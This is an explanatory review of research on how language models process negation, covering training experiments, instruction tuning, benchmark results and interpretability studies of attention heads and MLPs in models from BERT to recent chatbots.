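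The averages make BERT look better than it was, both before and after the new training. A model can only make this error with facts it knows, and BERT knew few of them. On facts from the database Wikidata, its top answer was right for 29 percent of the plain sentences, and it gave the denied answer to 21 percent of the negated ones. So it was repeating most of the facts it knew even when the sentence negated them. After the new training, it gave the denied answer to 12 percent of the negated sentences, which was a large improvement but still left many errors.

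A model can also have a low error rate without giving sensible answers. After training, the model's top answer for the company that does not develop iOS correctly changed from Apple to Microsoft, but it completed "Charles Nodier did not die in" with "vain". The method also worked less well on the larger BERT. At the same learning rate it didn't help, and at a much higher one it reduced the errors but also damaged the model's knowledge of plain facts. The researchers had to change the training settings to fit the larger model into memory, and they thought that more adjustment might help.

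These results still count against the idea that BERT's design caused its failures. Hosseini and colleagues kept all of BERT's layers but changed its training data and objective. They changed both at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of each.

### Does training on negation carry over?

Two years later, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) tried much more negation in *This is not a Dataset*. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to generate 381,300 true or false sentences, such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds". About two thirds contain a negation. The researchers then trained Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion weights, on 268,505 of the sentences and tested it on sentences about other words.

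Vicuna's accuracy rose from 58 to 96 percent, while two native English speakers who checked a sample agreed with the intended answers only about 90 percent of the time. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the dataset's patterns rather than what negation means, so they varied the training.

After training only on sentences without negation, Vicuna got 96 percent of those right but only about 6 percent of the negated ones, which is almost exactly what the NeQA formula gives for a model that ignores "not". After training only on negated sentences, it got 96 percent of those right and 4.5 percent of those without negation. After training on both kinds, it got about 96 percent of each right.

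This helps explain a result from Jang, Ye and Seo. They trained small OPT models on reversed prompts and found that the models got better at those but worse at ordinary prompts, so the average stayed near 50 percent. They called this a zero-sum game. But they trained the models only on reversed prompts, and a model can do perfectly on those by always giving the wrong answer, so the training didn't reward telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

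How well the model handled new kinds of negation depended on its training examples. It scored at least 94 percent on every kind of negation in the test after training on plain sentences together with negations outside the verb, as in "In no context lectures may be part of courses". When it learned from negated clauses such as "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers", it scored 96 percent on similar sentences but 35 percent on those with "in no context".

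The model did even worse on types of statement it had not been trained on. The dataset has eleven patterns, each for one relation between words, such as part and whole or opposites. Training on a single pattern never produced good results on all the others. Patterns about opposites were the hardest, because their negated sentences are true ("Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context"), whereas in many other patterns a negated sentence about related words is false. A model that has learned to link "no" with "false" will get the negated sentences about opposites wrong.

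García-Ferrero and colleagues concluded that exposure to negation does not lead models to generalize, and that dealing with it properly "may also require novel neural architectures". The evidence for the first claim is reasonably good for narrow training, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. All the training sentences came from a small set of templates, and a network of any design might learn a shortcut from such data. The researchers also required one-word answers and left chains of thought for later work.

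### What instruction tuning changed

The same dataset offers a direct test of instruction tuning, because some of the models came in versions with and without it. Google's T5 is a pretrained model, and Flan-T5 is the same model after training on a large mixture of tasks written as instructions. Similarly, Vicuna is LLaMA with further training as a chat assistant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before García-Ferrero and colleagues did any training of their own.

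| Type of sentence | Right answer | T5 | Flan-T5 | LLaMA 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, about related words | Usually true | 96.6 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Negated, about related words | Usually false | 2.8 | 96.1 | 12.2 | 85.1 |
| Plain, with a random word swapped in | False | 0.4 | 94.6 | 10.6 | 78.0 |
| Negated, with a random word swapped in | True | 99.8 | 6.2 | 90.2 | 2.6 |

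The pretrained models called nearly everything true. After tuning, they could tell true plain sentences from false ones, but they answered "false" to almost every negated sentence. Flan-T5's rise from 3 percent to 96 in the second row doesn't show that instruction tuning solved the problem, because in the last row the model rejected true statements such as "Bills are never part of human bodies".

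In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues found larger gains in OpenAI's models. They compared text-davinci-001, which they treated as the basic GPT-3, with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. They also tested adding a reminder that the question required reasoning about negation. Most of the tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, and three of these (SNLI-neg, MNLI-neg and RTE-neg) used the pairs that Hossain and colleagues had made by adding "not" to existing test sentences. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

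| Test | Chance | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 with reminder | Flan-T5 with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-neg | 33 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 47.7 |
| MNLI-neg | 33 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| RTE-neg | 50 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| NaN-NLI (part of a sentence negated) | 33 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 37.6 |
| MoNLI (general and specific words) | 50 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
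| Synonym or antonym? | 50 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 78.0 | 50.7 |

The older model scored close to chance on most of these tests, and the newer one scored well above chance on all but one. The reminder raised the newer model's scores further on the same five tests. Smaller models without such tuning had gained nothing from similar reminders.

MoNLI was the exception. It tests how "not" reverses an inference. If a man owns a dog, he owns a mammal, but if he doesn't own a dog, he may still own some other mammal. The test has only 200 items, so 54 and 47 percent are both compatible with guessing, and the drop between them may be due to chance. The 40 percent with the reminder is harder to explain by chance. Truong and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that dogs are mammals and applied this in the wrong direction when the sentence was negative. ChatGPT made the same mistake in an example they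 tried in February 2023, and gave the same faulty reasoning to explain its answer.

Text-davinci-003 also did slightly worse than text-davinci-001 at filling in blanks. On 3,360 negated facts collected by Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz, the researchers measured the share of the probability of a model's top answers that went to known wrong answers. It was 17 percent for text-davinci-001, 19.5 percent for text-davinci-003 and 8 percent for GPT-J, a much smaller model without such tuning. But a model can also get a low figure because it hasn't learned the relevant facts. The smallest model in the study completed "Paracetamol isn't a kind of" with "muscle", which is true but is little evidence that the model took account of "not".

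Truong and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning matters much more than size, because Flan-T5 beat GPT-3 on what they described as most of the sentence-pair tests with a sixteenth of the weights. In their figures, it did so on only two of the five, SNLI-neg and RTE-neg. Flan-T5 also had the advantage of the reminder. The training mixture Google published for Flan-T5 includes the three collections from which Hossain and colleagues made their pairs, so its training had included this type of question.

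### Was it human feedback?

Truong and colleagues' main comparison can't show what RLHF did, because text-davinci-001 was not a base model. Zhang and colleagues list it as already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. McKenzie and colleagues, citing OpenAI's index of its models, describe OpenAI's version of this method, FeedME, as fine-tuning on model outputs that human evaluators had rated highly. Human judgments had therefore already influenced the "basic" GPT-3, although without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

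The two models also had different starting points. OpenAI made text-davinci-003 by applying reinforcement learning to text-davinci-002, which came from code-davinci-002, a newer model trained on both text and code. A gain between 001 and 003 could therefore come from better pretraining, different fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or all three.

Zhang and colleagues tested the whole series on the same 100 NeQA questions, so the steps can be examined one by one. The figures are again percentages of correct answers.

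| Model | How OpenAI made it | Without negation | Negated | Negated, with hint | Negated, with solved examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Pretraining only | 76 | 33 | 51 | 65 |
| text-davinci-001 | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 88 | 31 | 49 | 89 |
| text-davinci-002 | Newer pretrained model, then similar fine-tuning | 94 | 56 | 88 | 98 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning on top of text-davinci-002 | 95 | 71 | 86 | 98 |

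Fine-tuning on demonstrations made GPT-3 better at plain questions and much better at following the worked examples, but no better at negated questions given on their own. The jump from 31 to 56 percent came with the newer pretrained model. The hint, which had left the previous model at chance, raised the newer model's score to 88 percent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised the score on the bare question from 56 to 71 percent, but it did not raise the score when the prompt included the hint or the worked examples. Probably, text-davinci-002 could already handle most of these negations and RLHF made it do so more often without that help. With 100 questions, however, a 15-point difference is only slightly more than twice the usual sampling error, so the true effect may be much smaller. OpenAI also disclosed little about how it trained these models, and Zhang and colleagues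 warn that the versions it sold differ from those in its published research.

Two other results suggest that feedback alone was not enough. Some of Anthropic's largest models in the Inverse Scaling Prize were trained with RLHF, and these fell below chance on NeQA like the rest. They may have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had trained them on dialogues and the organizers did not write the questions as dialogues. Jang, Ye and Seo also found that OpenAI's InstructGPT models did worse on reversed prompts as they grew. This result may not count against RLHF, even though OpenAI's InstructGPT paper is about that method. They ran their tests in September 2022, before OpenAI released text-davinci-003, when the models it sold as InstructGPT had instead been fine-tuned on demonstrations and highly rated outputs.

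The training data may also have overlapped with the test data. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knew which examples it had used for tuning, and that the gains might reflect practice on similar questions. SNLI, MNLI and RTE had been standard tests for years, and people writing instruction data could easily have drawn on them. If they did, the scores would overstate how well the models handle negation elsewhere. But such practice would still be a change in training rather than architecture, so it would not support the argument that transformers can't learn negation.

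The evidence on ChatGPT itself is thinner. In *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (2023), Jang and Lukasiewicz reported an improvement that extended to antonyms. In a small trial, Truong and colleagues gave ChatGPT some of their hardest items, saw strong performance, and cautioned that their main findings might not hold for newer models. Neither study could compare the same model before and after human feedback. The NeQA results are compatible with Jang's guess that human feedback was responsible, but they support at least as strongly the explanation that the underlying pretrained model was better.

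## How does a transformer compute negation?

Several researchers who blamed training for the failures also suggested that models might need a new architecture to handle "not". Two ways to check this are to try to write down weights that make an ordinary transformer handle the word, and to look inside trained models for a mechanism that handles it.

### A circuit built by hand

Take sentences like the ones BERT got wrong, such as "A robin is not a bird". Let $y$ be 1 if the noun is true of a robin and 0 if it isn't, and suppose earlier layers have stored $y$ at the noun's position. Let $n$ be 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The circuit should output 1 when the sentence is true and 0 when it is false, so it has to output $y$ when $n$ is 0 and $1 - y$ when $n$ is 1.

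An MLP takes input from only one position at a time, so an attention head first has to copy $n$ to the noun's position. The head's value can be 1 for "not" and 0 for every other token, and its queries and keys can be set so that, at the noun, "not" scores 10 points higher than any other token. In a ten-token sentence with "not", the head puts $e^{10}/(e^{10}+9)$, or 99.96 percent, of its weight on that word, so it copies a number very close to 1. In a sentence without "not", it copies exactly 0. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call moving information like this the fundamental action of attention heads.

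The MLP now has both numbers in one place and needs only two internal units. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves others unchanged:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(y+n) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y+n-1)$$

There are four cases to check.

| Sentence | $y$ | $n$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(y+n)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(y+n-1)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (false) |
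| A robin is a bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (true) |
| A robin is not a tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (true) |
| A robin is not a bird | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 (false) |

The output is right in every case. The small error in the copied number only changes the last output from 0 to 0.0004.

Jurafsky and Martin use the same two units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They also recount a 1969 proof by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that a single linear unit can't compute this function. Exclusive or is parity for a string of two bits, and parity is much harder to compute for long strings.

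The proof implies that a model can't handle "not" by adding up a fixed contribution from each word. Suppose "amphibian" puts "frog" 3 points ahead of "dog" as the next word, "mammal" puts "dog" 3 points ahead of "frog", and "not" always adds the same amount $c$ to the lead of "frog". Then "not an amphibian" favours "dog" only if $c$ is below −3, and "not a mammal" favours "frog" only if $c$ is above 3, so no value of $c$ works for both. The effect of "not" has to depend on the word it applies to, and the two ReLUs make that possible.

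The circuit shows that a transformer can make "not" reverse a statement in these sentences using one attention head and two MLP units. It doesn't show that training would find the necessary weights. Training failed to find the weights that exist for parity, but it is more likely to succeed with "not", because BERT learned a simple form of negation once Kassner and Schütze gave it labelled examples.

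A language model also needs much more than this circuit. The head reacts to any earlier "not", so the circuit would label "A robin that is not singing is a bird" false. The circuit can only classify finished statements, whereas a language model has to produce a suitable noun to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a...".

### How six models completed negated sentences

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied completions of this kind in six models, each with roughly 7 billion weights that anyone can download. They started with 81 questions written by hand, used GPT-4 to bring the number to 162, and put each question into four templates to get 648 pairs of prompts. In a typical pair, one prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the other has "indeed" in place of "not". Each prompt has one correct answer, in this case "dog"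 for the first and "frog" for the second.

The researchers counted a model as correct if it gave the right word a higher score than the wrong one as the next token. The six models were correct 92 to 97 percent of the time on plain prompts, but only 45 to 58 percent of the time on negated prompts.

But the models did respond to "not". Replacing "indeed" with "not" moved the two scores in the right direction, towards "dog" and away from "frog", in at least 95 percent of pairs for every model. A model can shift in the right direction and still get the answer wrong. For example, it might rate "frog" 50 times as probable as "dog" after the plain prompt and twice as probable after the negated one.

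This check is easy to pass. Models give "frog" a high probability after the plain prompt, so anything that lowers that probability will move the scores in the expected direction. Adding "very" shifted BERT's scores almost as much as adding "not". Zhou and colleagues repeated their measurement 500 times with random words in place of the answers and never got as large an average shift, so the shift isn't a coincidence, but "not" could still be merely lowering the probability of "frog". Better evidence that the models process negation comes from what happens inside them.

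A score near 50 percent doesn't mean the models were guessing, either. By the formula Zhang and colleagues used for NeQA, a model that gets 95 percent of plain prompts right and 50 percent of negated ones reverses its answer in response to "not" about half the time. The result also doesn't depend much on the choice of words. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and wrong answers for each prompt, accuracy on negated prompts was 53 to 64 percent, and the scores moved in the right direction in at least 97 percent of pairs.

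### Building "not Y" and suppressing Y

A model could get from "not amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. One is suppression, in which the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. The other is construction, in which it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of the whole phrase, which then raises the scores of words such as "mammal".

Earlier work gave more support to suppression. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small that act when the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text. These heads attend back to that word and lower its score. They do this whether or not the text contains a negation, but a model could use the same mechanism to avoid "amphibian" after "not".

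To see which method models use, Zhou and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers. They first looked at the vectors at the last token of Y. Using some of the prompts, they found the single direction in which vectors from prompts with and without "not" differed most clearly, then used it to classify vectors from other prompts. The classification was almost perfect by layer 4, so attention had already moved information about "not" to the position of the word it applied to, as the head in the hand-built circuit does.

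A model may not use the information found in its vectors, so the researchers intervened at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They ran a model on the plain prompt, saved the output of the attention heads in a few neighbouring layers, and inserted it into a run on the negated prompt. If those heads carry the effect of "not", the model should switch back from "dog" to "frog". In another experiment, they stopped the heads from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt. Both interventions suggested that heads in the middle layers carry the effect. In Llama 3.1, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they blocked the heads around layer 14.

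They then examined the output of these heads with the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the network directly into scores for every word, as if it had come out of the last layer. When the prompt said "not gas", the heads' output promoted "solid". For "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for places not near the ocean it promoted "inland". None of these words has to appear in the prompt, so the model must have combined "not" with the meaning of the phrase after it.

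To test this on the whole dataset, the researchers took the ten most strongly promoted words in each layer from 10 to 18 and asked another language model whether any of them related to "not Y". In more than 80 percent of the examples, at least one did. They repeated the procedure with the most strongly demoted words, and in more than 30 percent of the examples, some of those words related to Y. For a prompt about places not in Europe, for instance, the heads lowered the scores of "Europeans" and "european". The counts for promoted and demoted words both peaked at layer 14.

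These figures are good evidence that Llama 3.1 does both, but weaker evidence that construction is more important. Nine layers with ten words each give 90 chances to find a match, and a match is more likely for construction because many more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "Asia". The prompts may also favour construction. Unlike "A robin is not a", "An animal that is not an amphibian" leaves a manageable set of answers that a model can learn to promote.

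The final step takes place in the MLPs after layer 14, mainly between layers 17 and 25. Zhou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an MLP's output into a small number of learned patterns, each of which raises or lowers the scores of particular words. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one pattern promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For "not in Asia", another promoted "England", "USA" and "Paris". But they checked only about 20 examples by hand and found such patterns in eight. They traced the path of "not" and the resulting output more fully than how the network combines "not" with Y, which is the step the two ReLUs perform in the hand-built circuit.

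A study of a much smaller model gives only weak support for this account. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also found that the heads most involved in negation were in the middle layers, 4 to 6 in GPT-2 Small. Switching these heads off appeared to make the model less sensitive to negation on the researchers' own sentences, but slightly more sensitive on an outside test set. Their measure is also questionable, because it counts the model as correct when a word becomes more probable after a negation, even in pairs such as "can jump" and "cannot jump".

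### The heads that favour "frog"

Llama 3.1 can build a representation of "not an amphibian" by layer 14, but it still often ranks "frog" above correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found "shortcut heads" in later layers, attention heads that push the answer back towards the word most strongly associated with the prompt. "Amphibian" and "frog" often appear together, so a head that promotes "frog" whenever "amphibian" is in the prompt usually improves the prediction, but makes it worse when "amphibian" is negated.

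The evidence for this comes from an experiment that disabled the heads. At the last position of the prompt, each head could attend only to the first token and to the last token itself. The first token marks the start of the text and carries no meaning, so a head restricted in this way can't bring in anything from the words between. The heads and the MLPs still run. The restriction is milder than it may seem, because the heads in these models already put 64 to 80 percent of their attention weight on those two tokens on average.

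They applied the restriction from a chosen layer to the end of the network, tried every starting layer, and reported the best result. They also used the logit lens to skip the later layers altogether. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Plain prompts | Negated prompts | Negated, later heads restricted | Restriction starts at layer | Negated, later layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
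| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 | 59.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 | 61.6 |

Restricting the later heads raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 points in all six models, while accuracy on plain prompts stayed close to its original level. The models received no further training, so whatever produced the extra correct answers was already in the weights. Reduced certainty alone can't explain the gain, because it would have moved accuracy towards 50 percent, and accuracy rose well above that.

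Skipping the later layers helped less, probably because it also removed the MLPs that promote words fitting "not Y". Another possible reason is that vectors from the middle of a network are harder to turn into sensible scores.

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they reported results on. Even so, about a third of the answers to negated prompts remained wrong, so the later heads can't be the whole explanation. The mechanism for negation may also be too weak in some cases, which is what *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) concluded about instruction-tuned models.

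### When the shortcut appears

Zhou and colleagues traced how the problem developed by testing copies of OLMo 2 that its developers had published from different points in pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50 percent throughout, so the dip suggests that OLMo 2 learned which words go together before it learned to override those associations when a prompt contains "not". Anthropic's models in the Inverse Scaling Prize had also become less accurate on negated questions as pretraining went on.

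This order fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that models learn rare kinds of sentence late. But at each point, Zhou and colleagues measured only the model's answers and did not look for shortcut heads. Their results show that the bias appeared early but only suggest that the heads did too.

### Is the design to blame?

Pretraining produced a representation of phrases such as "not in Asia" in Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. This is stronger evidence that transformers can represent negation than the hand-built circuit, which a skeptic could say training would never produce. An appendix to the study confirms that all six models were base models, so this ability didn't come from instruction tuning or RLHF.

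That also counts against the argument, made by Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz and repeated in Quanta Magazine, that a model can't learn "not" from text alone. A recent base model may have seen some instruction examples late in pretraining, but OLMo 2's scores already moved in the right direction at an early stage.

In Llama 3.1, the attention heads around layer 14 help the model with negation, while those around layer 17 get in the way. Both sets have the same design and differ only in their learned weights, so attributing the shortcut to attention doesn't show that the architecture causes it.

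The study's prompts follow four templates and use explicit words such as "not", "no" and "cannot", so its results don't cover "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody". The models were small by the standards of 2026, and they had to choose between two words without writing anything first. The study excluded instruction-tuned models to avoid confusing the effects of pretraining with those of later training. Its accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often a finished chatbot gets a negation wrong.

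The narrow range matters less for the claim that the architecture can't handle negation, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. The evidence does fit a more limited claim, that pretraining gives models of this size a way to handle "not" along with associations that often override it. If that is right, post-training wouldn't have to create the ability. It could improve the answers by strengthening some heads and weakening others.

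## How often do deployed models still ignore a negation?

Deployed models have been through post-training, which could have improved how they handle "not". In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested whether it had by asking models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got the plain question right, it gave a different answer to the negated question only 48.0 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 60.3 percent.

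### The same answer to opposite questions

The questions came from six existing test sets. Two cover facts, two cover reasoning about invented people and places, and two cover pictures. A program added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question. After filtering, 105,048 pairs remained, and about half of them went into the final test.

They counted only questions that a model answered correctly in plain form. A model that repeats its correct answer after the question is negated is ignoring the negation, but one that gets both versions wrong may lack the fact. Kim, Koo and Lim, in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, had criticized earlier studies for not separating these two causes of error. In the NeQA formula, $s$ is the chance that "not" has its proper effect, and the rate of changed answers is a rough estimate of it.

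The table gives percentages averaged over the six sources, or over the four text-only sources for Llama and OLMo, which can't process pictures.

| Model | Plain questions right | Answer changed after negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
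| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

When a model did change its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city when the question asked for a capital.

Size helped in Gemma 3, the only family tested at several sizes. Its rate rose from 39 percent with 4 billion weights to 63 percent with 27 billion, whereas NeQA showed inverse scaling. But the largest Gemma did better than both commercial models, which had learned more of the answers, so general ability doesn't guarantee a good result.

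Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, as measured by the probability they gave it after the question without the negation. A system that uses what it knows to rule out answers should repeat them less often as its confidence rises. The surer it is that New Delhi is the capital of India, the more easily it should name something else.

### Why confident answers survive

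Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. In the question "What is not the capital of Spain?", attention in layers 8 to 11 carries information about "not" to the words "the capital of". Attention in layers 22 to 25 then carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

There, "not" changes the vector in much the same way whatever the question is about. Subtracting the average change made Gemma return to its original answer in up to 49 percent of the cases where it had avoided that answer. The subtraction had much less effect in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, so other models may rely less on one common signal.

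In later layers, the signal makes some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which they use to retrieve "Madrid" on the plain question. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which raises the scores of cities in general. Some MLP units then raise the score of a particular city, such as Paris, and it tends to be the same city whatever the original answer was.

So the model makes Madrid less likely and Paris more likely, rather than working out "any city except Madrid". This fails if Madrid was so likely to begin with that it remains the top answer. It also tends to fail if the usual substitute is the answer to avoid, as Paris would be in a question about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and test set, the models changed their answers less often on questions of this second kind than on the rest.

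Gemma's failures fit this account. In one of the heads that retrieve the answer, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36 percent to 9 when Gemma changed its answer, but only from 38 percent to 17 when it repeated its answer. In 606 cases of repetition, the researchers doubled the effect of "not" on 256 of the MLP units. Gemma then avoided the original answer in 41 percent of those cases, without further training.

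The explanation for the effect of confidence is less certain. If confident answers survive because the model retrieves them more strongly, the retrieval heads should support the original answer more in the failures than in the successes. Tests on all four models found no such difference.

Zhou and colleagues mainly blamed shortcut heads in later layers for overriding a correct representation of the negated phrase, whereas Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction itself can be too weak or favour the wrong word, even without interference from another mechanism. Both accounts may be right, since Zhou and colleagues studied base models choosing between two words and Yoon and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models giving free answers.

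### Training the repetition away

If the correction is too small, training can try to enlarge it. The researchers' method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), starts from the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer. Let $z$ be the scores after the plain question and $z'$ the scores after the negated one. The training target exaggerates the difference between them:

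$$\text{target} = z + \beta\,(z' - z)$$

Here $\beta$ is the smallest value, no less than 1, that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by as much as the original answer led on the plain question. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, a lead of 4, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, so Madrid still leads. Multiplying those changes by $\beta$ gives targets of $10 - 2\beta$ for Madrid and $6 + \beta$ for Paris, and Paris leads by 4 when $\beta$ is about 2.7. A more confident original answer has a bigger lead, so it gets a bigger correction.

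The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, one of the two sets of facts, and penalized it for changing its answers to plain questions. They did the same with three standard methods. In the table, variety is the percentage of answers that differ from the most common one, averaged over categories such as cities.

| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other five sources | Right kind, other five sources | Variety, PopQA |
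|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 86.5 |
| Penalty for the original answer | 99.95 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 75.2 |
| Examples of other answers | 96.8 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 8.0 |
| Direct preference optimization | 100.0 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 73.6 |

Every method removed most of the repetition, but the standard ones had side effects. The penalty, which Hosseini and colleagues had used on BERT, trained Gemma to avoid certain answers without showing it suitable replacements, and over 40 percent of its changed answers on the other sources were of the wrong kind. Direct preference optimization had a similar problem. Training on examples led Gemma to repeat a few stock substitutes, and the most common one in a category made up 92 percent of its answers on average. ALiT largely avoided these problems, and Gemma's average score on four general tests fell only from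 78.0 to 77.7 percent.

The size of ALiT's gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper's figures are not all consistent. The paper splits the results by whether the original answer was also the favourite substitute. The rates after ALiT are 40 and 67 percent in the two groups, so the overall rate cannot be 85 or 97 percent.

Still, training Gemma for two passes through about 15,000 pairs greatly reduced a failure that some researchers had thought might need a new architecture to fix. Training on facts also improved its answers to negated questions about pictures and invented people. García-Ferrero and colleagues had seen gains carry over much less when they trained Vicuna on narrow sets of sentences. But the negated questions in all six sources have much the same form, so Gemma may not have improved at other uses of "not".

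### Would a person take "not" for a slip?

People rarely need to ask what is not the capital of India. Someone who got the question in a message might assume it contained a typo and answer "New Delhi". Gubelmann and Handschuh had made a similar objection to the sentences used to test BERT. The filtering in the new study doesn't address this objection, because Yoon and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore whether a question was natural and to check only its grammar, clarity and meaning. They also don't report how people answer the questions, so there is no human score to compare with 48 or 60 percent.

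Some of the results are hard to explain by saying that the models treat "not" as a mistake. If they did, we wouldn't expect them to do so more often when the original answer was also the one they most often substitute. One of the sources also uses unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where a reader has less reason to suspect a mistake than in a question. Yet all eight models changed their answers less often on these than on PopQA's questions. Both explanations probably apply to some extent, and the rates shouldn't be read as the chance that a chatbot ignores "not" in an ordinary request.

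It is also unclear from the study whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before they answered. This matters because PaLM did far better on NeQA when it wrote out its reasoning first. If the commercial models answered immediately, their rates describe only how they perform without reasoning first.

Another concern is that GPT-5.6 Luna filtered the questions and judged the answers, and was also one of the models tested. Three of the researchers agreed with 98 percent of its verdicts on whether Gemma 3 12B's answers were repeats, but they didn't check its verdicts on its own answers or Claude's. Repeats such as "New Delhi" are easy to recognise, so judging errors could hardly explain rates this low, but possible errors are a reason not to make much of the gap between the two commercial models.

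### When "yes" could mean either thing

Yes-or-no questions with "not" are also ambiguous. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models a statement such as "Savir must be at the party" and asked whether another followed from it, such as "Savir will probably be there". They negated some of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and others with "not correct" or "not valid". The intended answer was the same either way. The models answered with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

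| Model | Right with "incorrect" or "invalid" (%) | Right with "not correct" or "not valid" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2 | 29.8 |

A score of 17.5 percent, far below guessing, suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 systematically interpreted the question in the opposite sense. That may be sensible, because in ordinary English "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" invites the listener to agree, and "yes" means that he will. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this. A model that ignored "not" would give the same replies as one that understood the question as most people would, so the low scores don't show which happened.

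The polite reading doesn't explain everything, though. "Is it not probable that...?" also sounds like an invitation to agree, yet the models averaged 57 percent on it and 29 percent on "Does it not follow that...?". The clearest result is in the middle column, where the negation was unambiguous. The better models were right most of the time there but still made many mistakes. Negation caused only some of these. Many of the 29 models were strongly biased toward "yes" or toward "no", even on questions without negation.

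A habit of this kind may also explain a widely quoted result about ethics. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models dilemmas, such as one about a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The researchers counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the robbery. On this measure, four small open models endorsed the proposed actions 24 percent of the time when the statement used "should" and 77 percent when it used "should not".

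The small models agreed with 24 percent of the "should" proposals and 23 percent of the "should not" ones, and disagreed with about three quarters of each. They may have ignored "not", or they may have tended to disagree with any proposal, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

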